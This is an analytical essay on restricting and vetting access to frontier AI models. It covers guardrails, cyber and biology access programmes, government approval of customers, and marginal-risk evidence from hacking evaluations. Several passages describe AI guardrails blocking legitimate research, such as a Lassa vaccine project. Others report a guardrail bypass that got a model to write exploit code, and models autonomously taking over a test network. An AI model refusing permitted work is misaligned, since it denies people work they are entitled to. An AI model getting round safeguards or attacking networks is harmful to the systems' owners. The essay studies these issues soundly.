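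Supporters of restriction can answer that science needs enough independent people with enough access to catch errors, and has never needed everyone to own the best instrument. A provider could give a few hundred researchers that access without opening the model to everyone. Lambert would mostly agree. He asked Anthropic for a programme that gives academics and nonprofit researchers a version without the safeguards, and he accepts that the company might first check who they are. In an earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the visible filters on biology and hacking frustrating but consistent, and said Anthropic was within its power to impose them.

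The reply works less well for the guardrail on AI development. It affects few users, but many of them are the people best able to check Anthropic's claims about AI. Lambert and Konwinski each have a fallback, though both would prefer not to rely on it. Lambert regards Olmo, an openly developed model, as proof that open AI science is viable, and Konwinski thinks that researchers with smaller budgets may find methods that rich companies overlook.

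### Decisions without appeal

Konwinski's main complaint is about who has the authority to restrict access. He grants that the people running the leading companies are mostly thoughtful, but says the problem with Anthropic's hidden guardrail was that they "assumed the decision was theirs to make". When a public agency revokes someone's licence, it normally has to give notice and reasons, let the person respond, and allow an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. When an AI provider blocks a researcher's field, the researcher has no general right to these protections, even if the effect on their career is just as large.

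Public protest can serve as a rough appeal. Anthropic changed the hidden guardrail within days because well-known researchers complained. But a little-known doctoral student cannot get a policy reversed that way, and Anthropic itself decided the complaint against it.

*A Fable about the future of power* adds that outsiders cannot settle the matter by examining motives, since a sincere company and a power-hungry one might take the same steps. Transformer therefore puts the question of who decides ahead of why. It has no confident answer, and notes that a government that forced a company to sell to its competitors would also cause problems. Governments can also cut people off abruptly, as the June suspension showed, and foreign researchers cannot vote in the country that gives the order.

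The companies' defence is that someone has to decide before a launch, and that they know their models best. A public hearing about a dangerous model might take a year and might require revealing the danger to discuss it. These are good reasons to let a company act first in an emergency, but much weaker reasons to let it be the only judge afterwards, when there is time for someone else to review the evidence.

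This objection applies to release as much as to restriction. If a company publishes dangerous weights, the people who might die in an epidemic have a stronger claim to be heard than the people who lose a research tool when access is restricted. Anyone who applies the objection consistently must want outside review of both decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) distinguishes permission to use a technology from the authority to help shape it, and argues for the second. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) proposes enforceable procedures and a means of redress for AI systems in public spaces, but expressly denies that this amounts to a general right to AI services. People who gain a say in these decisions could still vote for strict limits.

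### Who loses most

When OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to "trusted" users, the Digital Rights Foundation, a group based in Pakistan, raised the question of fairness between countries. Its notice, *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), asks who decides which users are legitimate and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. The notice is short and gives no example of a researcher whom OpenAI turned away, but the worry is understandable, because a company checking applications will find it easier to trust a university it has heard of.

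The evidence from cybersecurity is firmer. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, reviewed the membership of the Mythos programme and found American technology companies, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but no African government, network operator or university. He names only some of the members, so he may have missed African organisations among the 150 or so that joined in June. If he is right, the argument that restricting access gives defenders a head start does not hold for African defenders. When comparable models reach attackers, the banks and mobile-money services they protect will face the same attacks as everyone else's. Gorsky puts the yearly value of Africa's mobile-money transactions at about $1.4 trillion.

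Some of the programme's benefits cross borders. When a member fixes a flaw in Firefox or Linux, the fix protects anyone who installs it, in Lagos as well as in London, but it does nothing for software that only an African bank uses.

Gorsky's own figures also show that access alone would change little. In 2023 Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals and the United States had 482,985. Africa has 18% of the world's people and under 1% of its data-centre capacity. Running a defensive model takes skilled people, and they are scarce. But Gorsky points out that a tool that lets one person do the work of a team is most valuable where teams are hardest to staff. Exclusion may therefore harm a small security office in Nairobi more than a bank in New York.

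For university researchers, the barrier is often price. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes researchers at poorer universities who rely on the free tiers of commercial models, which a company can limit or withdraw at any time. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and when Anthropic announced that subscribers would soon have to pay for it by use, some predicted a "permanent underclass", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’*. The complaint about inequality is fair, but it is a weak argument against guardrails, because removing them would not make the model affordable for researchers who can't pay for it now.

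Open weights would help some of these people more than hosted access would. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which have the specialised chips that AI uses. People in other countries can download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers, without sending their data abroad. But the openness that gives a country independence also lets anyone remove the guardrails, and Gomes, who works for the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes that the two are inseparable. Small models are also no substitute for frontier models, which few poor countries could run even if they had the weights.

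Rich countries have begun to worry as well. Kahn reports that the British government is studying how losing access to American models would affect the country, partly because of the June suspension. Britain can at least spend £1.1 billion on an AI hardware plan. Any comparison also has to include the harm that restriction might prevent, such as a pandemic, which would also kill people in poor countries, where hospitals have less spare capacity.

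### A public that cannot try the technology

Some people who want AI development to pause have noticed that keeping strong models from consumers can make warnings about those models less convincing. People who have never used such a model may dismiss the warnings as hype, even when they come from inside the companies. That happened to some extent with Mythos Preview, when critics asked why they should believe a company about something they could not see. Once Fable 5 was public, the Boston team could count how often it handed over health questions, and thousands of users could see for themselves what it did well. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Transformer, wrote after using it that he felt less like a wizard than a "patron" who pays for the work and judges the result, which he could not have learned from a benchmark score.

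People form sensible opinions about nuclear power without operating a reactor, and they rely on inspectors to tell them what they cannot see. Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute gave the public useful evidence about Mythos Preview while most people still had no access to the model. Personal experience can also mislead, because someone who gets good recipes and spreadsheets from a model learns nothing about whether it could help someone make a virus.

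Inspectors look for dangers they have already listed, but a general-purpose model also affects people through millions of ordinary uses that no tester would think to try. Social scientists can't study those effects until the public has the model. Withholding it does prevent the effects for a while, which leaves less to study. But a model used inside a few partner companies can still change hiring or banking, and the people it affects have no way to examine it. The argument is therefore strong against keeping a model entirely private, but much weaker against releasing a public version with some subjects blocked, because people can still learn most of what the model can do.

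### Does anyone have a right to access?

Some critics would call restriction unjust even if all the predictions above were wrong. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies train models mostly on knowledge that the public produced, and so should not limit the results to those who can pay. It compares AI to a public library and points out that copyrights and patents expire because society ultimately has a claim on knowledge. Existing law does not go nearly that far. As the paper acknowledges, the European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers but gives citizens no right to use a model.

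The obvious reply is that a company owes nobody its product. A novelist who learned to write from library books doesn't have to give her novels away. If training on public knowledge does create a debt, a company might meet it through taxes, payments to writers, or a free model that is good enough for most purposes. The debt wouldn't entitle anyone to the strongest model. Crowcroft and colleagues were also thinking mainly about price and scarce energy, and even a strong right to share in knowledge does not obviously include a right to endanger strangers.

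The reply is less convincing when people need the product to do their work. Konwinski compares AI with railways, telecommunications and electricity. Many countries require railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on reasonable terms, because a refusal can shut a person out of ordinary economic life. If frontier models become as necessary to research as electricity, refusing to serve a whole field of study is more serious than an ordinary business limiting its service.

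Even so, a railway that must take all passengers can refuse explosives. By analogy, a provider with a duty to serve everyone could block dangerous biology if it had good evidence of the danger and applied the same rule to all users. It would have much more trouble defending a rule that falls mainly on its competitors, or one that admits a famous university but excludes an equally careful group in Karachi.

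Whether researchers need a particular model depends on what they study. Someone who uses a model to sort parliamentary speeches by topic can usually switch to another and check its accuracy against hand-labelled examples, losing mostly time or quality. Someone who studies how Fable 5 affects its users cannot switch, because results from another model would not answer that question. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how scholars can have full formal academic freedom and still be unable to investigate the systems that shape public policy. It does not argue for a general entitlement to unlimited computing. People who study the models themselves therefore have the strongest claim to access, and that claim covers what they need for their research.

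The company may not be the one that has to meet this need, either. Societies that consider electricity essential usually share the cost of supplying it, and Konwinski wants public money and philanthropy to help pay for a research commons with its own computers and state-of-the-art models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes grading access by what a system can do, with separate tiers for learning, exploration and full frontier use. A public guarantee of the lower tiers would meet the needs of most students and many social scientists, but researchers who study frontier models themselves would still have to ask the providers for access.

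## The case for vetted access, and the dispute over who does the vetting

Supporters of vetted access agree that some answers are too dangerous to give to everyone, but they think blocking a whole subject does too much harm to people with good reasons to work on it. They want providers to judge the person as well as the request. A hospital's security team and a criminal planning to attack the hospital may ask for the same exploit in the same words. A classifier that checks only the wording has to allow both requests or block both. If the provider has vetted the security team, it can help the team and still refuse the criminal.

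Vetting can justify answering a request that a provider should otherwise refuse. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking is malicious, *H* the harm a malicious person would do with the answer, and *b* the benefit to an honest one. Answering does more good than harm if (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *H*. Suppose that *H* is 10,000 times *b*. If one person in 1,000 is malicious, the expected harm is about ten times the expected benefit, so the provider should refuse. If vetting reduces that to one in 100,000, the expected benefit is about ten times the expected harm. But vetting may also raise *H*, because the people who pass are often experts and can do more with a dangerous answer. If *H* is 20 times larger for them, the expected harm is again greater than the expected benefit. The checks therefore have to be stricter when experts could do more damage.

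### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the idea in *Structured access*. He began with a problem in publishing dual-use knowledge, which is that someone who knows enough to use a tool for good usually knows enough to misuse it. This makes practical knowledge harder to release in part than facts about warheads, where a government can reveal the number it has and keep other details secret. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The release was useless except to users who found a substitute for that code online, and they got the whole chatbot.

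Hosted access avoids this problem, since people can use a model without receiving the information they would need to rebuild it. The provider can build limits into the model and set rules about who may use it and for what. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients. The developer could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Vetting would leave everyone else with a model that knows some medicine.

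OpenAI was already doing some of this with GPT-3, an early language model. It approved users before giving them access, treated some uses as generally safe, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Shevlane suggested going further by offering different levels of access to different kinds of user. He compared this approach to that of laboratories that make synthetic DNA, which have to check that a customer's order is safe.

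### Programmes for security work

By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were running vetted-access programmes. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that in April OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to give more evidence that they were genuine defenders.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the levels of access as of June. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard guardrails. Approved people and organisations were blocked less often when doing defensive work, such as taking malicious software apart to see how it works. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weak points, and access could require further approval. OpenAI considered each applicant's identity, plans and risk, and whether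 the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This last test probably favours a large security company over a student, even if both are honest. Approved users could test only systems they owned or had permission to test, and could not pass their access on to customers.

Anthropic expanded its own programme on 6 October. Anyone can use its public models to review code or fix known flaws, but according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), those models block most security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for people who need more access. All three include Mythos 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models.

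| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays |
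| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it takes certain security measures, such as replacing its API keys weekly. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also run background checks, use devices it controls, and supply evidence from other sources. A testing firm could cite a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or an accreditation from a body such as CREST. A smaller firm with neither must, among other things, have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

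In all three tiers, nobody may use the models for extortion, election interference or physical damage, and the biology guardrails stay on. Anthropic warns that its classifiers will sometimes block work that a tier permits.

### Programmes for biology

OpenAI has two programmes for biologists. The first, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use its ordinary models for legitimate biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person responsible for watching for it. Applicants must promise to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

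The second programme gives access to the GPT-Rosalind models. When it launched in April, OpenAI admitted only qualified business customers in the United States. They included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in June.

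OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how the programme worked in November. A verified member of the organisation applies and explains the research, OpenAI reviews the application, and an owner or administrator then accepts the terms. OpenAI decides which of two tiers, Discovery or Research, the organisation qualifies for. Discovery covers everyday tasks, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and uses an older model under stricter monitoring. Research gives access to the strongest models, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has approved only a limited set of organisations to use. Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan, which does not include the API. OpenAI also invites academics to apply for help with biodefence projects.

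Anthropic's biology programme began later. In August, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would have to keep using its Opus models for now, because Fable blocked professional biology and drug development work. The company was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and had just enrolled its first participants. R&D World described the programme as open by invitation only to selected American organisations. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November, life scientists could apply.

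Neither company states on its programme pages how many applicants it has admitted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people the companies turn away, or which countries and kinds of institution those admitted come from.

### Social scientists and AI researchers

These programmes are of little use to social scientists. A university can apply to Anthropic's cyber programme, but it is for people who do security work. That description fits a computer scientist who looks for software flaws much better than a criminologist who studies the people selling those flaws.

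Both companies also have programmes for academics in general, which mostly lower the price of ordinary access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers approved faculty and postdoctoral researchers three free subscriptions for up to a year. Its list of eligible fields includes biology, computer science, mathematics and physics, but no social science. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers free or discounted seats to research groups in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering "and related fields". A sociologist who uses computational methods might persuade Anthropic that their work is in a related field, but the company has sole discretion over eligibility.

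Any researcher can apply to Anthropic's AI for Science programme for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but Anthropic says the programme doesn't include access to non-public models. OpenAI has a similar scheme, and reminds researchers who think they were banned because of their work that its ordinary usage policy still applies to them.

Academic AI researchers are eligible for the cheap subscriptions, but those leave the guardrails in place. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber guardrails, and its other vetted programme is for life scientists. In June, Nathan Lambert asked Anthropic to give AI researchers a way past the limits on frontier AI development that Fable 5 had at launch, but neither programme does this.

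### Does a good affiliation mean a trustworthy person?

Providers cannot observe what an applicant intends to do, so they check things they hope go along with good intentions, such as a job, a registered company or a list of publications. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Anthropic's system blocked a security researcher in the morning and approved the same person three hours later. It inferred from the first approvals that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or credited discoveries. That guess rests on a few early cases, but it is consistent with the published requirements for Red Team Access.

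A good record shows that someone is competent, but a competent person can still be dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Such research is often dual use, so the cases do not show that the scientists meant harm, but they do show that a provider can't assume a request is safe just because a scientist made it.

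Supporters can reply that vetting can deter misuse without detecting anyone's intentions. An approved user has given a real name, so the provider can trace misuse and ban the person, and the police know whom to look for. Anthropic also requires most participants in its cyber programme to let it keep their data for monitoring. These conditions give someone planning an attack good reasons not to apply. The argument is strongest for ordinary criminals, who want to stay anonymous, and weaker for attackers who expect to die or are protected by a hostile government.

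Vetting can also fail by excluding honest people who lack the right paperwork. Individuals cannot apply for Anthropic's two higher cyber tiers, so a freelance security tester needs a company to apply. OpenAI's biology programmes are for institutions. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company describes applying as an individual for work outside the job. The identity check succeeded, but OpenAI turned the application down, and its support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had accepted the same person immediately. The researcher suspected a software bug, which is quite possible, but an honest applicant is still locked out if they can't reach anyone who can fix it.

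Access has also depended on location. GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's biology programme both started with American organisations, and OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is still only for American universities. A researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa, had a related problem. The researcher wanted to search the virus's genes by computer for parts that could go into a vaccine, but ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help because they treated parts of the work as sensitive. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, helped design the vaccine components, which the researcher then prepared to test in the laboratory.

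This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have approved the laboratory if it had applied. But it shows that people in Nigeria are harmed if approval is slow or unlikely, because Lassa fever matters far more there than in the countries where these companies found their first approved users.

Some requirements also cost money, because an organisation needs staff to run background checks, manage devices and watch for misuse by insiders. A small laboratory may not have those staff. The requirements matter because an attacker who steals an approved user's password gets everything the vetting was supposed to protect. Without lowering the standard, a provider could help poorer institutions meet it, or let several laboratories share a secure workspace run by a larger one.

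### Giving people results instead of the model

Anthropic also gives people it has vetted less closely indirect access to Claude Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when people can direct a model themselves. A security product can instead run the model in the background and give the customer only a list of suggested patches, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 this way, and it allocated $35 million in credits to organisations securing open-source software.

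Giving users finished results instead of direct access to the model works well when they want a specific, harmless product, and it could help a bank or a small office that would never qualify for direct access. It works less well for a biologist exploring an unfamiliar virus, who often doesn't know in advance which questions to ask. Social scientists might accept finished results for sorting documents, but not for studying how the model itself treats people.

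### Dependence on the provider

Researchers who need a company's approval may hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI's terms for biology research let the company suspend or end access, at its sole discretion, to protect its services "or its business". That last phrase could be read to cover a critical paper that puts customers off. Anthropic's terms for its cyber programme are narrower. The company can reduce or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, though it also judges this at its sole discretion.

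The terms might discourage researchers from criticizing the provider, but nobody can tell from the terms alone whether anyone has stayed silent. A researcher who softens a conclusion, or drops a project before it starts, leaves little evidence. Scientists already depend on people with an interest in their results, such as drug companies that own trial data. They have partial remedies, such as disclosing the arrangement or insisting on the right to publish. A provider could also promise in writing never to remove someone for criticizing it.

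The danger also varies with the research. A chemist who uses GPT-Rosalind to design a drug will rarely find anything that embarrasses OpenAI, but a political scientist who tests whether ChatGPT favours one party may well. If vetting spreads beyond biology and security to studies of political bias and the like, the provider will be choosing who examines its models, and readers will have reason to wonder which applicants it refused.

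### How the US government came to approve customers

In June 2026 the US government took on part of the vetting. President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for examining the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished the framework by the end of the month. By then a separate government order had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

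On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the Trump administration's request, only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were about 20 such customers and that OpenAI had not named any. OpenAI had judged the model to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and below its own risk threshold, but admitted that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks.

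OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step and expected to widen access within weeks, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Hours later, Anthropic said the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which had stronger guardrails, stayed offline for a few more days, so during that time the government was more willing to trust a short list of users than guardrails.

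Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that the administration was choosing who got access "company by company", with no law, process or oversight. She had co-written a bill to regulate AI, but complained that political appointees were making these choices without rules that anyone could read or contest.

Three weeks later, the dispute had spread to the companies' partner programmes. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC's sources said Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations on their lists. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. CNBC's report relied on two unnamed people, but Anthropic's account of its October programme confirms that the government takes part in reviewing the most powerful tier.

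*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. A company that has watched the government force a rival's models offline may feel that it needs permission before acting, as it would under a licensing system.

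Defenders of the government can point out that OpenAI expected the restriction to last only weeks, and that officials had to do something about models that were good at finding ways into critical networks. But companies might fare better under a licensing law than under the informal system, since a law can set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how its framework worked.

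### Who should do the vetting?

Shevlane expected people to object that structured access gives developers too much power, and he suggested giving the decisions to other bodies. Governments could write the rules and companies could apply them, as shops do with laws against selling alcohol to children. Independent civil society bodies could set the standards instead. He also imagined a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities.

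He doubted that publishing models would solve the problem, because a person who downloads a model is free to use it but gains no say in the rules for everyone else. *The Right to AI* makes much the same argument. Critics of the companies could accept this and still reject today's programmes, in which the provider or the government makes the rules and applicants have no say.

Providers know the most about their own models and can see what users do with them, but they know little about applicants beyond what the documents show. Governments can check criminal records and intelligence reports, but they may understand the models less well. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the June action against Anthropic. An independent body would have to hire experts and get information from providers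 and governments, either of which might withhold it.

Each of them would also have its own interests. A provider wants large customers and may not want to give access to competitors or critics. A government may favour domestic companies or its political friends, and may want the models for spying. Shevlane noted that structured access could deny models to governments that would use them for political repression, but a government in charge of vetting is unlikely to deny itself access. An independent body has fewer reasons to favour anyone, but it needs funding. If the providers pay for it, they may gain influence over it, so a levy fixed by law would be safer than voluntary donations.

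The existing appeal arrangements are weak. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme try again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic also makes the second decision. OpenAI tells people who have questions about a GPT-Rosalind decision to follow the instructions in their notice or contact support. Courts can sometimes review a government decision, but a list that officials describe as voluntary is hard to challenge, especially for a customer who never learns why it was left off. An independent body could assign appeals to reviewers who took no part in the first decision. But if that body vetted for every provider, a mistaken refusal would shut the applicant out everywhere, whereas the security researcher whom OpenAI rejected could still turn to Anthropic.

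Several institutions could share the vetting. Anthropic already relies on outside bodies when it accepts a CREST accreditation or a CVE credit as evidence of a firm's competence. It could keep monitoring its models while another body checked applicants against published criteria and a separate panel heard appeals. For university researchers, a research council or an ethics board might confirm that a project is real and supervised. Ethics boards usually know little about viruses or exploits, so the most dangerous work would still need specialists to review it.

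Whoever does the vetting will probably face more blame for approving an attacker than for refusing an honest researcher, because only the attack would make the news. Under that pressure, vetters will tend to refuse too often, even if they have no commercial or political motive. Publishing regular figures on refusals, by country and type of institution, would let outsiders check whether this is happening.

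## Does restriction prevent harm or only delay it?

Refusing access to a dangerous applicant protects nobody if that person can get the same help from a model anyone can download. The main factual disagreement between supporters and opponents of restriction is how often this happens. Testers have good evidence about this for hacking but much less for biology.

### Marginal risk

In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues assessed open models by their marginal risk, which is only the harm a release adds. Suppose attackers with existing tools would break into 100 companies in a year, and a new model would raise the number to 130. Withholding the model could then prevent at most the 30 additional break-ins.

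Whether restriction prevents harm or only delays it depends on attackers' other tools and on other defences. Ben Brooks's commentary for AI Frontiers points out that banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. If these defences would stop an attack whichever model the attacker used, a better model adds little harm.

A model's marginal risk can also fall as rivals catch up, so one that helps attackers a great deal in April may give them almost nothing extra by December. But ten releases that each add a little could together turn a tool that helps experts into one that anybody can use, even though no developer would find much marginal risk in its own release. It therefore makes sense to compare a new model with the last one that defenders could cope with, as well as with its nearest rival.

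### Finding a flaw

The best-known evidence for small marginal risk comes from Aisle, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, described giving small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models found the first flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. On the second, subtler flaw, one model gave a full explanation, another gave most of it, and one labelled the code safe.

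Fort argues that finding and fixing flaws involves separate jobs: searching a large program for suspicious parts, recognising a flaw, discarding false alarms and writing a patch. Building an exploit is a further job. He says cheap models can already do much of this work inside a well-designed system, and that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere may find more than one brilliant detective would. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the security engineer Niels Provos reproduced findings like those of Mythos by using Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which anyone could buy, with better supporting software.

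But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code for the models. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show that open models could find and exploit either flaw unaided. When Aisle later gave six models a corrected version of the first piece of code, only one recognised in all three attempts that it was safe. Four reported a flaw in most or all of their attempts. A defender who relied on those four would waste a lot of time on false alarms.

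The security company Semgrep made the task more like the one Anthropic had set. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester, Semgrep gave several models the whole files containing the two flaws and told them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right part of the file. The essay also notes that Aisle has a commercial interest in the answer, and that Bruce Schneier, who dismissed Mythos as marketing, apparently advises Aisle.

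Some of the essay's evidence supports the sceptics. On general hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos and cost less. When the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, had its code scanned with Mythos, the scan found one minor flaw. People and other AI tools had already checked cURL thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

In June, Anthropic itself argued that the marginal risk from one specific way around Fable 5's guardrails was small. Amazon researchers had used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Their report alarmed the US government and led to the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including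 the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration.

Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so it had a reason to look for this result. The test was also narrow. It showed that the bypass had released nothing special, which is compatible with Anthropic's continued claim that Mythos 5, without those guardrails, was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the bypass more than 99% of the time, and admitted that it would also stop more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier inconvenienced users and prevented almost no harm.

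### Carrying out an attack

Finding a flaw is an early step in an attack. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets in exploiting each one. The highest level lets an attacker run any code on the target. According to the essay on Mythos, Mythos Preview reached that level on 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 reached it on one or two.

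Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later gave the same test to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never reached the top level. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 is much larger and newer than most of the models Aisle tried, so its failure suggests that Aisle's results do not extend to building exploits.

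The strongest evidence of large marginal risk is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and, unlike them, no route deliberately left for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, failed every time.

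Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs in AISI's test, at a median cost of about $168. AISI had switched off the models' guardrails, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting inside. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a well-built network from within, but weak evidence about whether they can break in from outside or avoid a security team's notice. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be able to do more than the test required.

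The result also supports OpenAI's decision to place both models in "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk. A model can qualify by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, relying on guardrails to restrain the abilities shown in the test. It offers a version that refuses less only to approved security users.

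In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a smaller advance on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

These results conflict less than the debate over them suggests. A skilled attacker can do the parts of the work that a cheap model does badly, so a stronger model mainly saves them time. An unskilled attacker needs a model that can do everything, and models differ widely in tests of whole attacks. Restricting the strongest models should therefore hinder amateurs more than experts.

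A small marginal risk would also weaken part of the case against restriction. If cheap models can do nearly everything Mythos does, attackers gain little from its release, but the defenders Anthropic left out have also lost little. A critic therefore cannot easily argue both that the danger is hype and that exclusion leaves African banks defenceless.

### How long the lead lasts

Restricting access to a model helps only until attackers can get a comparable one elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without guardrails.

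The length of the gap depends on the task. The first two rows below are AISI's own comparisons. The last two combine the Kimi K3 results with earlier results for Mythos Preview, with the gap counted from that model's announcement in April.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
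| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Completing that attack at least once in 10 attempts | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 3 months |
| Fully exploiting flaws in Chrome | None; Kimi K3 managed 0 of 41 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | More than 3 months |

The third row makes the gap look smaller than it probably is. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview three times. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32, which is closer to Opus 4.6's average than to Mythos Preview's.

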